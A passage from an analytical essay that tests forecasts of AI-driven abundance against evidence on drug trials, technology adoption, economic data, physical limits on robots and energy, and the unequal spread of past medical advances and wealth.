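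To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to know how many cancers the screening had missed, which they could learn only by following the women for two years and counting the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. The last women joined in December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. Screening with AI missed 12% fewer cancers, though the difference could have been due to chance.

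A better AI system might have detected more tumours, but researchers would still have had to wait until 2024 to count that year's cancers. It will take even longer to learn whether fewer women die. Some benefits were clear much earlier. Interim results in 2023 showed that AI cut the work of reading images by 44%. But the software in the trial was about five years old by the time the full results came out.

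### Drugs designed with AI

AI-designed drugs have done well in early trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared drugs that small companies had developed with AI with other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI group passed phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, the first good test of whether a drug works. Too few drugs had gone through phase 3 to compare the groups there.

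If AI raised phase 1 success to 75% for all drugs and changed nothing else, the overall success rate in the table would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be valuable, but far less than a tenfold improvement. The sample of AI drugs was also small, and AI might have helped choose easier projects rather than design better molecules.

Drugs developed using AI have had mixed results in trials. In 2023, an eczema drug from the British company BenevolentAI proved safe in a phase 2a trial (an early, small phase 2 trial) but did not relieve symptoms better than a placebo. In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials. Its designers used both machine learning and detailed physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

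Rentosertib fits the name better, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

In a phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was mainly meant to check safety, and the estimates are rough because there were so few patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo.

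In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of an innovative drug developed with generative AI. If that is correct, no such drug had yet completed the usual path to approval.

Bristol Myers Squibb's trial of a different drug for the same disease, admilparant, gives an idea of what comes next. The company tested the drug in about 1,255 patients and measured their breathing after 52 weeks. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that the 60-milligram dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of the 120-milligram dose was not statistically significant. Few people would have predicted that result for the larger dose, and such surprises are one reason to run large trials.

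Insilico needed only about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for further testing. Human trials of the drug, rentosertib, began by early 2022, and the first phase 3 patient took it about four and a half years later. Phases 1 and 2 take 5.9 years on average. If phase 3 and the review take the average time, patients could buy rentosertib in the spring of 2031, about 12 years after the project began. That would be several years faster than usual, but still longer than a "compressed century" is supposed to last.

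### Factories, cars and habits

Amodei notes that doctors generally use new drugs once regulators have approved them. In many other fields, inventions can go unused for decades while the people who might use them reorganise their work.

Electricity is the classic example. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until around 1920. Paul David (1990) explains the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

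In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so every machine had to stand near a shaft. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

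Making full use of electricity often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until power companies grew larger. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

Driverless cars are a current example of slow adoption. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. By late 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

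In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

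Regulators may have delayed a safer technology, but they also had reasons for caution. A driverless car can crash less often than people do and still behave dangerously at a closed road. Rare events also take a long time to measure. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be normal over 270 million miles. Waymo would have to drive much further to show precisely how many lives its cars save.

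### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such delays are typical. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan compares AI's likely importance to that of the industrial revolution.

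After a technology is invented, it still has to be turned into products that people adopt. Most people had no use for the discovery of how electromagnetism works until somebody built a motor or a lamp. Similarly, a hospital that gets a better AI model still has to connect it to patients' records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain the staff.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the view in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. They criticise AI company leaders for ignoring such obstacles, and others for treating existing institutions as fixed. If drug trials are the bottleneck, they argue, the next question is how to test drugs faster.

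Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If this gap lasts, organisations will need people to direct and check AI's work for longer, which would slow adoption.

Critics such as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, think AI may differ much more from earlier inventions. An AI system can rewrite a company's software, draft its applications to regulators and teach its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A commenter on the Economic Innovation Group's post about bottlenecks adds that AI systems can pass on everything they have learned in seconds by copying files. If an AI system could do whatever a remote employee does, a firm might need to change little to start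 using it.

AI has spread quickly. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after launching it. People already had the phones and computers they needed to use it, whereas households in 1882 had to wait for electrical wiring.

But many people can use a technology long before organisations change around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most American firms used it lightly or not at all. An office where people use a chatbot to write the same reports as before is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

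New firms can avoid this problem because they have nothing to reorganise. Roland observes that the gains in early drug trials have appeared at small companies that built their research around AI from the start. If such firms grow and replace older ones, adoption could be much faster than it was with electricity. But even new firms have to wait where customers, courts or regulators must agree first.

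### What economic data show so far

The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). But GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that buys foreign equipment, only $25 adds to American GDP.

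Furman puts the imported share at about three quarters, so imports account for about 1 point of the 1.3. He then used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also allows for knock-on spending and higher interest rates, and estimated that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, increased the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that these estimates come from only one model.

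Growth figures can look more exciting. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment surged by 37.4%. But chip imports also surged, and house building fell. In later official figures, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

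All of this measures demand for AI equipment, and a data centre that nobody ever used would add just as much to GDP during construction. The last invention argument depends on what people can do with AI once it is running, so productivity is a better test. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which is fast by recent standards. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% once the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder is excluded. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, a compressed century would require growth of about 12.5% a year.

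A single year of this measure is unreliable, and the data end before the major mathematical results of the autumn, which will take time to affect production. Firms may also be spending now on changes that will pay off later, as factory owners did before the 1920s. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began too early for generative AI to have caused it. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise over the next several years as workers and firms learn to use it better.

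## Estimates of physical limits: energy, materials and robots

Building a better-designed house still takes cement, wiring and builders. Even if science sped up tenfold, people's living standards would depend on how fast factories, mines and power stations could grow. Optimists expect machines to do nearly all of that work, including building more machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

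As in the economic models where machines do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Robots and factories would build more robots and factories, and output would keep doubling until something else ran short. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this loop could last longer than the one in software, because better software eventually needs more chips, whereas an automated industry could make its own.

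### How fast could factories copy themselves?

One way to estimate the doubling time is to start from construction times. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, not counting permits. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of these factories do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every 2.5 years.

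MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how quickly robots could pay for more robots. A robot working day and night works about five times as many hours as a full-time employee. If each employee it replaces costs $50,000 a year, the robot earns its owner about $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity and repairs, a $100,000 robot pays for itself in a little over five months. But wages for such work would fall as robots multiplied, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to build the next robot.

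*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. US government tables list what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Other tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Binder finds that output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, and that making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result.

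That rate assumes people consume nothing. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If people consumed half of output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would also start slowly, because few of the necessary machines exist. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and physical goods become more expensive at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

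In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that robot factories using existing technology could double in about a year. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise output tenfold within a few years. They think molecular machines might later copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling.

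The evidence for such speeds comes largely from biology. Fruit flies have brains and can move and handle objects, yet in ideal conditions a population of them can double its total mass in less than a week. So physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But robots need refined metals and computer chips, while flies grow from food that is easy to digest. Nobody has yet built a machine that can make all its own parts.

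### Where robots stand in late 2026

These estimates assume robots that can do almost any physical job, which today's robots can't. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), using Counterpoint's data, reports that the year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

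More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing and logistics together took 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Factories use far more robots of older types, mostly fixed arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

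In September, Tesla was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoid robots a week, but their hands broke and their AI didn't carry over well to new tasks, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). A month later, Musk estimated that the first deliveries to other companies would come around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla still has to make fingers soft enough for delicate objects but durable enough for constant wear. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, because it has no working fleet to collect data from.

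Binder argues that clumsy hardware is a smaller problem than it seems, because a clever enough controller could do a lot with crude tools. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and people with simple two-pronged hooks in place of hands have farmed and welded. These are good examples, but a robot also has to last long enough to recover its price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks, so a robot that wore out after a month would lose money.

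### Supply chains, permits and leftover tasks

Even if robots became good enough tomorrow, companies would need time to make them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the parts in a humanoid robot with the world's output of each part. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Existing factories make enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

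If demand for robots suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They base this partly on wartime production. American output of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but a synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

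Ten million robots a year would still be few compared with the world's workforce. About 900 million people work in industry, including mining and construction. If each robot did the work of five people, replacing all of these workers would take 180 million robots, or 18 years of production at that rate. If production doubled every year instead, replacing them would take less than five years. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, so their figures cover only the beginning of an industrial explosion.

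Permits could slow construction further. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if one country waived them and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would be under great pressure to follow. So far, though, Western countries have not matched China's pace of construction despite losing a lot of manufacturing to it. A new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes at least two years in the West.

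Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that they could all learn the remaining work. Twentyfold growth might still be enough for the last invention argument, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting luxuries that cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions.

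### Energy for ten billion people

Americans used about 94 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. That is 99 exajoules, or about 290 gigajoules for each of 340 million people. Averaged over the year, each person used about 9.2 kilowatts, counting industry and transport as well as homes.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). For sunlight, Martin Wild and colleagues estimated in 2013 that an average of about 185 watts reaches each square metre of the Earth's surface, day and night. In terawatts (trillions of watts), the comparison is:

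- **Ten billion people at American energy use:** 10 billion × 9.2 kilowatts = 92 terawatts.
- **The world today:** 600 exajoules ÷ 31.6 million seconds = 19 terawatts.
- **Sunlight reaching the surface:** 185 watts × 510 trillion square metres = about 94,000 terawatts.

If everyone used as much energy as Americans do, the world would therefore need nearly five times as much energy as it uses now, but only a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the surface. The true requirement is probably lower. About two thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost when they burn, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Solar panels and electric motors avoid most of that loss, so roughly half as much energy, about 45 terawatts, might provide the same services.

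Solar panels supplied an average of about 0.3 terawatts in 2025. Solar energy grew by 30% that year, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). At that rate, it would reach 45 terawatts in about 19 years. An industrial explosion could shorten that time, though in Binder's simulation electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

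### When waste heat would matter

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, however efficient they become. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add new heat to the planet, which warms until it radiates the extra energy into space. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) estimates that this warming is now below 0.1 °C but could reach about 3 °C within a few hundred years.

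The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, one degree of warming takes 1.3 watts per square metre, or about 660 terawatts over the Earth's surface. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) calculates that 22,000 terawatts would add 12 °C, even without feedbacks such as melting ice.

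If energy use starts at 19 terawatts and grows at a rate g, it reaches P terawatts after ln(P ÷ 19) ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

| Level of energy use | 2% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 terawatts (American use for ten billion people) | 80 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| 660 terawatts (about 1 °C of warming) | 179 years | 37 years | 14 years |
| 22,000 terawatts (12 °C or more) | 356 years | 74 years | 27 years |

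These are growth rates for energy, which can differ from growth in income. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025.

At 92 terawatts, waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.14 °C even if all the energy came from fusion, so it would not prevent ordinary abundance. It would, however, seriously limit endless growth. Weekly doubling of energy use, for example, could not last long on Earth, because use would pass 660 terawatts in just over five weeks.

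Solar power on the ground avoids most of the problem, because the surface would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight is limited. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from fuels on the planet. Industry in space could keep growing without heating the Earth, as long as it didn't send the energy down.

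### Land, metals and recycling

Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would produce about 40 watts per square metre in places where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre. Supplying 45 terawatts would take about 1.1 million square kilometres of panels. With gaps between the rows, the solar farms might cover about 2.4 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Algeria. That is under 2% of the world's land, whereas farming uses about a third.

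Producing much more energy than this would take a lot more space. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy. That is true only if the panels capture all of the sunlight and it is unusually strong. With the panels described here, supplying that much energy would take about 13% of the oceans.

There may be enough copper to supply 45 terawatts of solar power, but mining it at today's rate would take decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a solar plant needs 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt of peak output. If plants average a fifth of their peak, supplying that much power would take about 1.2 billion tonnes. That is less than a fifth of the 6.6 billion tonnes that they estimate people could eventually mine from known and undiscovered deposits, but more than 50 years of output from today's mines, which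 produce about 23 million tonnes a year.

The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that major mines had recently taken more than 16 years on average to get from discovery to production. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1% of output in an automated economy, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth. This addresses cost better than delay, because a shortage of an essential input can hold up everything else even if the input is cheap. AI could shorten the search for ore and the engineering studies, and robots could speed up construction.

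If copper mining doubled every year, the 6.6 billion tonnes would last about eight years. The first four years would use about 5% of it, and by then mines would be producing 16 times as much as they do now. Even if output then fell back to ten times today's level, the rest would last less than 30 years, so recycling would become essential. If recyclers recovered 90% of the copper each time, every tonne mined would provide ten tonnes of use in the long run, compared with two tonnes if they recovered 50%. Ordinary rock contains vastly more copper, but in such low concentrations that extracting it would need much better technology or very cheap energy.

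### What would have to become cheap

The absolute limits are sunlight, land, the atoms in the Earth's crust and the heat the planet can safely radiate. An American standard of living for ten billion people appears to fit within them. Gears, factories, mines and permits limit how fast people could reach that standard.

Ending ordinary material want would require several technologies to become cheap together. Clean electricity and storage matter most because, as Hassabis argues, they would also make things such as desalination cheap. Desalinating seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, so supplying 150 litres a day to each of ten billion people would take about 0.2 terawatts, a tiny part of the 92 terawatts. Solar panels already cost less than a two-hundredth as much per watt as in 1976, so fusion would help but isn't essential.

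People would also need durable robots that can build houses, grow food and maintain other machines, as well as cheap steel, cement and fertiliser made without fossil fuels. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if humanoid robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut their price by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500. Robots have many more moving parts than solar panels, so their price may well fall more slowly.

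Engineering estimates like these are good evidence that abundance is physically possible, but they don't show whether anyone will bring it about. Binder thinks the countries and companies that own the machines would probably reinvest most of the output to keep up with their rivals. Production could then double every year or two and go mostly into more factories and weapons, while many people still lacked decent homes.

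## Who would get the abundance, and what would stay scarce

Even a product that is cheap to make can take many years to reach the people who need it, as happened with HIV drugs.

### HIV drugs after 1996

At a 1996 conference in Vancouver, doctors learned that combinations of drugs could turn HIV from a fatal disease into one people could live with. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient each year. In 2000, only about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa was getting treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines* reports that more than 8,000 people a day were dying of the disease in developing countries. UN agencies and major donors argued against paying for treatment there, preferring to spend the money on prevention, according to *The first decade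 of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*.

The price was far above the cost of making the pills. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so several Indian companies could copy the drugs and compete with one another. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. The patent holders' lowest announced price for the same drugs was about $1,000.

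Poor countries still needed the legal right to buy the copies and the money to pay for them. Forty-one drug companies had sued South Africa's government in 1998 over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to get. They dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November, members of the World Trade Organization agreed in the Doha Declaration that countries could interpret patent rules in ways that protect public health. Two new programmes, the Global Fund and the American government's PEPFAR, then began to pay for treatment on a large scale. By 2008, generic copies made up 95% of the HIV drugs that donors bought.

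A year's treatment now costs as little as $35, according to the Global Fund's *HIV and AIDS*. UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) reports that the share of people with HIV who get treatment rose from 24% in 2010 to 78% in 2025, while annual deaths fell from 1.3 million to 570,000. Treatment eventually reached most patients, but in 2010, 14 years after the Vancouver conference, about three quarters still went without it.

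The price of HIV drugs is no longer the main obstacle to treatment. About 8.8 million people with HIV are not on treatment. At $35 per person a year, drugs for all of them would cost about $310 million, less than 2% of the $18.7 billion available for HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. A better drug would not remove most of the other obstacles. Many of these people don't know they have the virus, and some live where clinics are scarce or where laws against gay sex make it risky to visit one.

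Access can also shrink. International funding for HIV programmes fell by 18% in 2025, as The Financial Express reports in *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*. Some countries spent more of their own money, so total funding fell by only 6%. In 62 countries that sent early data to UNAIDS, the number of people taking drugs to prevent infection fell by 38% in a year.

A newer drug has spread faster. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, went on sale in the United States in 2025 for more than $28,000 a year, according to Filter's *Landmark Deals Drop New Injectable PrEP From $28,000 to $40*. Its maker, Gilead, lets six other companies make it royalty-free. From 2027 it should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). Generic versions should arrive within three years of the main trial results,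 instead of the usual six or more, according to Access to Medicine Foundation's *Edging closer to lenacapavir access in low- and middle-income countries* (2025).

Charging rich countries hundreds of times as much as poor ones lets a company recover its research costs without pricing out the poor. If AI companies or drug makers did the same with AI's discoveries, the delay in reaching poor countries could be much shorter than it was for the first HIV drugs. But the seller has to agree to this. The medical charity MSF points out that the countries outside the lenacapavir deal have about a quarter of the world's new HIV infections.

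### Vaccines and food

COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly but distributed unequally. A model in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccination prevented about 14.4 million deaths in its first year. By August 2021, however, high-income countries had received 1.6 billion doses and low-income countries 33 million, according to *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* (Ferranna, 2023). That was more than one dose per person in high-income countries and about one for every 20 people in low-income countries.

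Lack of money was only one reason poor countries struggled to get COVID-19 vaccines. Governments with vaccine factories served their own people first, other rich countries bought up much of the remaining supply, and export bans held back doses that donors had promised. Few poor countries could make vaccines themselves, and manufacturers were reluctant to share their know-how. COVAX, an international sharing scheme, eventually delivered almost 1.9 billion doses. By July 2023 supply was no longer short, and weak health systems and distrust of the vaccines had become bigger obstacles. Only 27% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course, compared with 75% in high-income ones.

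*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would have happened if countries had shared the available COVID-19 vaccine doses equally from the start. In the model, 1.3 million fewer people died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021, but deaths in high-income countries rose by about 22% unless those countries eased their restrictions more slowly. Governments that answer to their own voters therefore had a reason not to share, and would have the same reason if a new AI-designed medicine were in short supply.

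Hunger is different because the world as a whole is not short of food. In 2022 the world's food supply was 2,985 kilocalories per person per day, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2022* (2024). Most adults need less than that, although the figure includes food that households throw away. Yet about 645 million people went hungry in 2025, and 2.69 billion could not afford a healthy diet, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). About 750 million of the people who couldn't afford a healthy diet lived in upper-middle- and high-income countries, Third World Network notes.

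Better farming alone would not make a healthy diet affordable for everyone. Such a diet costs an average of $4.28 a day, adjusted for differences in local prices, and processing, transport and selling account for 70% to 75% of what shoppers pay for food. If AI made everything that happens on the farm free, the diet would still cost about $3.10 a day. Robots that drove lorries and ran warehouses could reduce the remaining cost, but they would not end the wars that keep food from people. Hunger has fallen for three years in a row, from 8.6% of the world's population in 2022 to 7.8%, so progress is possible without any breakthrough.

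### Phones and poor countries

Mobile phones reached poor people much faster than HIV drugs did. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and roughly 45 by 2010. Amodei cites phones as a technology that spread through markets without help from charities. Companies could profit by selling poor customers cheap handsets and a few minutes of calls at a time, and buyers could see the benefit immediately. Unlike HIV drugs, phones didn't need a doctor's prescription, and a few masts could serve a whole district.

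Some of what AI offers should spread in the same way. Lessons, legal advice and a first opinion on a rash can reach people through the phones they already have. But surgery still requires hospitals, and clean water requires pipes.

Amodei is less hopeful about poor countries as a whole than about biology. He is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because the economy "involves a lot of constraints from humans", such as corruption and weak institutions. He is most optimistic about health, since campaigns have already eliminated smallpox, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

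Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the natural spread of new technology. The precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for long periods in the late twentieth century. He says growth of 20% would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income per person in five to ten years.

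Even the upper end of that range is slightly optimistic. Ten years of 20% growth would raise Amodei's starting figure of $2,000 per person to about $12,400, close to China's roughly $13,000. But he means growth of the whole economy, and the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, so the average per person would reach only about $9,700. That would still be the fastest escape from poverty in history, though Amodei stresses that it is "not what happens by default".

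Poor countries might not be able to catch up with rich ones once machines do most of the work. In the past, they have caught up by using imported machines and methods to make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if robots can replace workers anywhere, a large workforce no longer gives investors a reason to come. Some countries could sell oil or metals instead, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

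A country that simply adopts AI late would also fall further behind. A country ten years behind the leaders has 82% of their income if everyone grows by 2% a year, but only 16% if everyone grows by 20% a year. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* describes a more detailed model in which late adoption leaves incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

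A ten-year delay may feel less severe to the people living through it than it looks in percentage terms. They would have what the leaders had ten years earlier, which would be a great deal after a decade or two of 20% growth. But someone who needs an operation may not be able to wait that long.

### Who owns the machines

Wages make up roughly 60% of income in rich countries, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. Adding capital has not pushed workers out so far because machines have needed people to operate them. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while a carpenter becomes more valuable when hammers are plentiful. This would change if robots could use the hammers themselves.

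In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future. They think nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and inequality would keep growing from one generation to the next.

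Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. American incomes before taxes and benefits score 0.42, but wealth scores 0.75 and publicly traded shares more than 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Many others own little except a house, and a modest house would be no use for building robots. They suggest that the coefficient for income could reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

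With a Gini coefficient of 0.95, the richest 1% could, for example, receive 96% of all income. If a compressed century had multiplied total income sevenfold, everyone else would average only about 28% of today's average income. The economy would have to grow almost 25-fold for them to reach today's average. These figures are adjusted for prices, so they already account for goods becoming cheaper.

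Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. For it to vanish, either machines must be better value than people at every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour for ever. People keep adding machines only while the return covers the value the machines lose each year, plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for delaying their spending. Rapid progress raises the required return because it makes machines obsolete sooner. A robot that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn about 35%. If returns eventually fell below the required level, the build-up would stop and labour would keep some share of income.

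Workers could also earn more in total from a smaller share of income. If total income tripled while labour's share halved from 60% to 30%, total wages would rise by 50%. That wouldn't help people who had lost their jobs, and Albrecht's argument barely covers how the remaining wages would be divided between workers.

Ben Thompson doubts the scenario for another reason. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he questions whether today's property laws would survive in a world where AI did everything. That doubt seems fair for any forecast that spans generations, but it leaves open who would gain if the laws changed.

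Amodei takes a position between these two. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to become more productive at the other 10% and to earn more. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that this will no longer work, and that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

### Taxes, basic incomes and public stakes

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They accept that it would slow growth. Taxing inheritances should slow it less, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

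Albrecht objects that for as long as people still work, a tax on capital would hurt them, because it discourages investment and so leaves each worker with fewer machines and lower wages. The two arguments apply to different stages, so a tax that would be harmful in 2030 could be necessary later, though it would be difficult to judge when to switch.

Capital can also leave a country to avoid a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If returns are 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after about eight years. If robot factories earn 100% a year, it takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments would have to agree on a worldwide tax, and they are not very hopeful that governments could.

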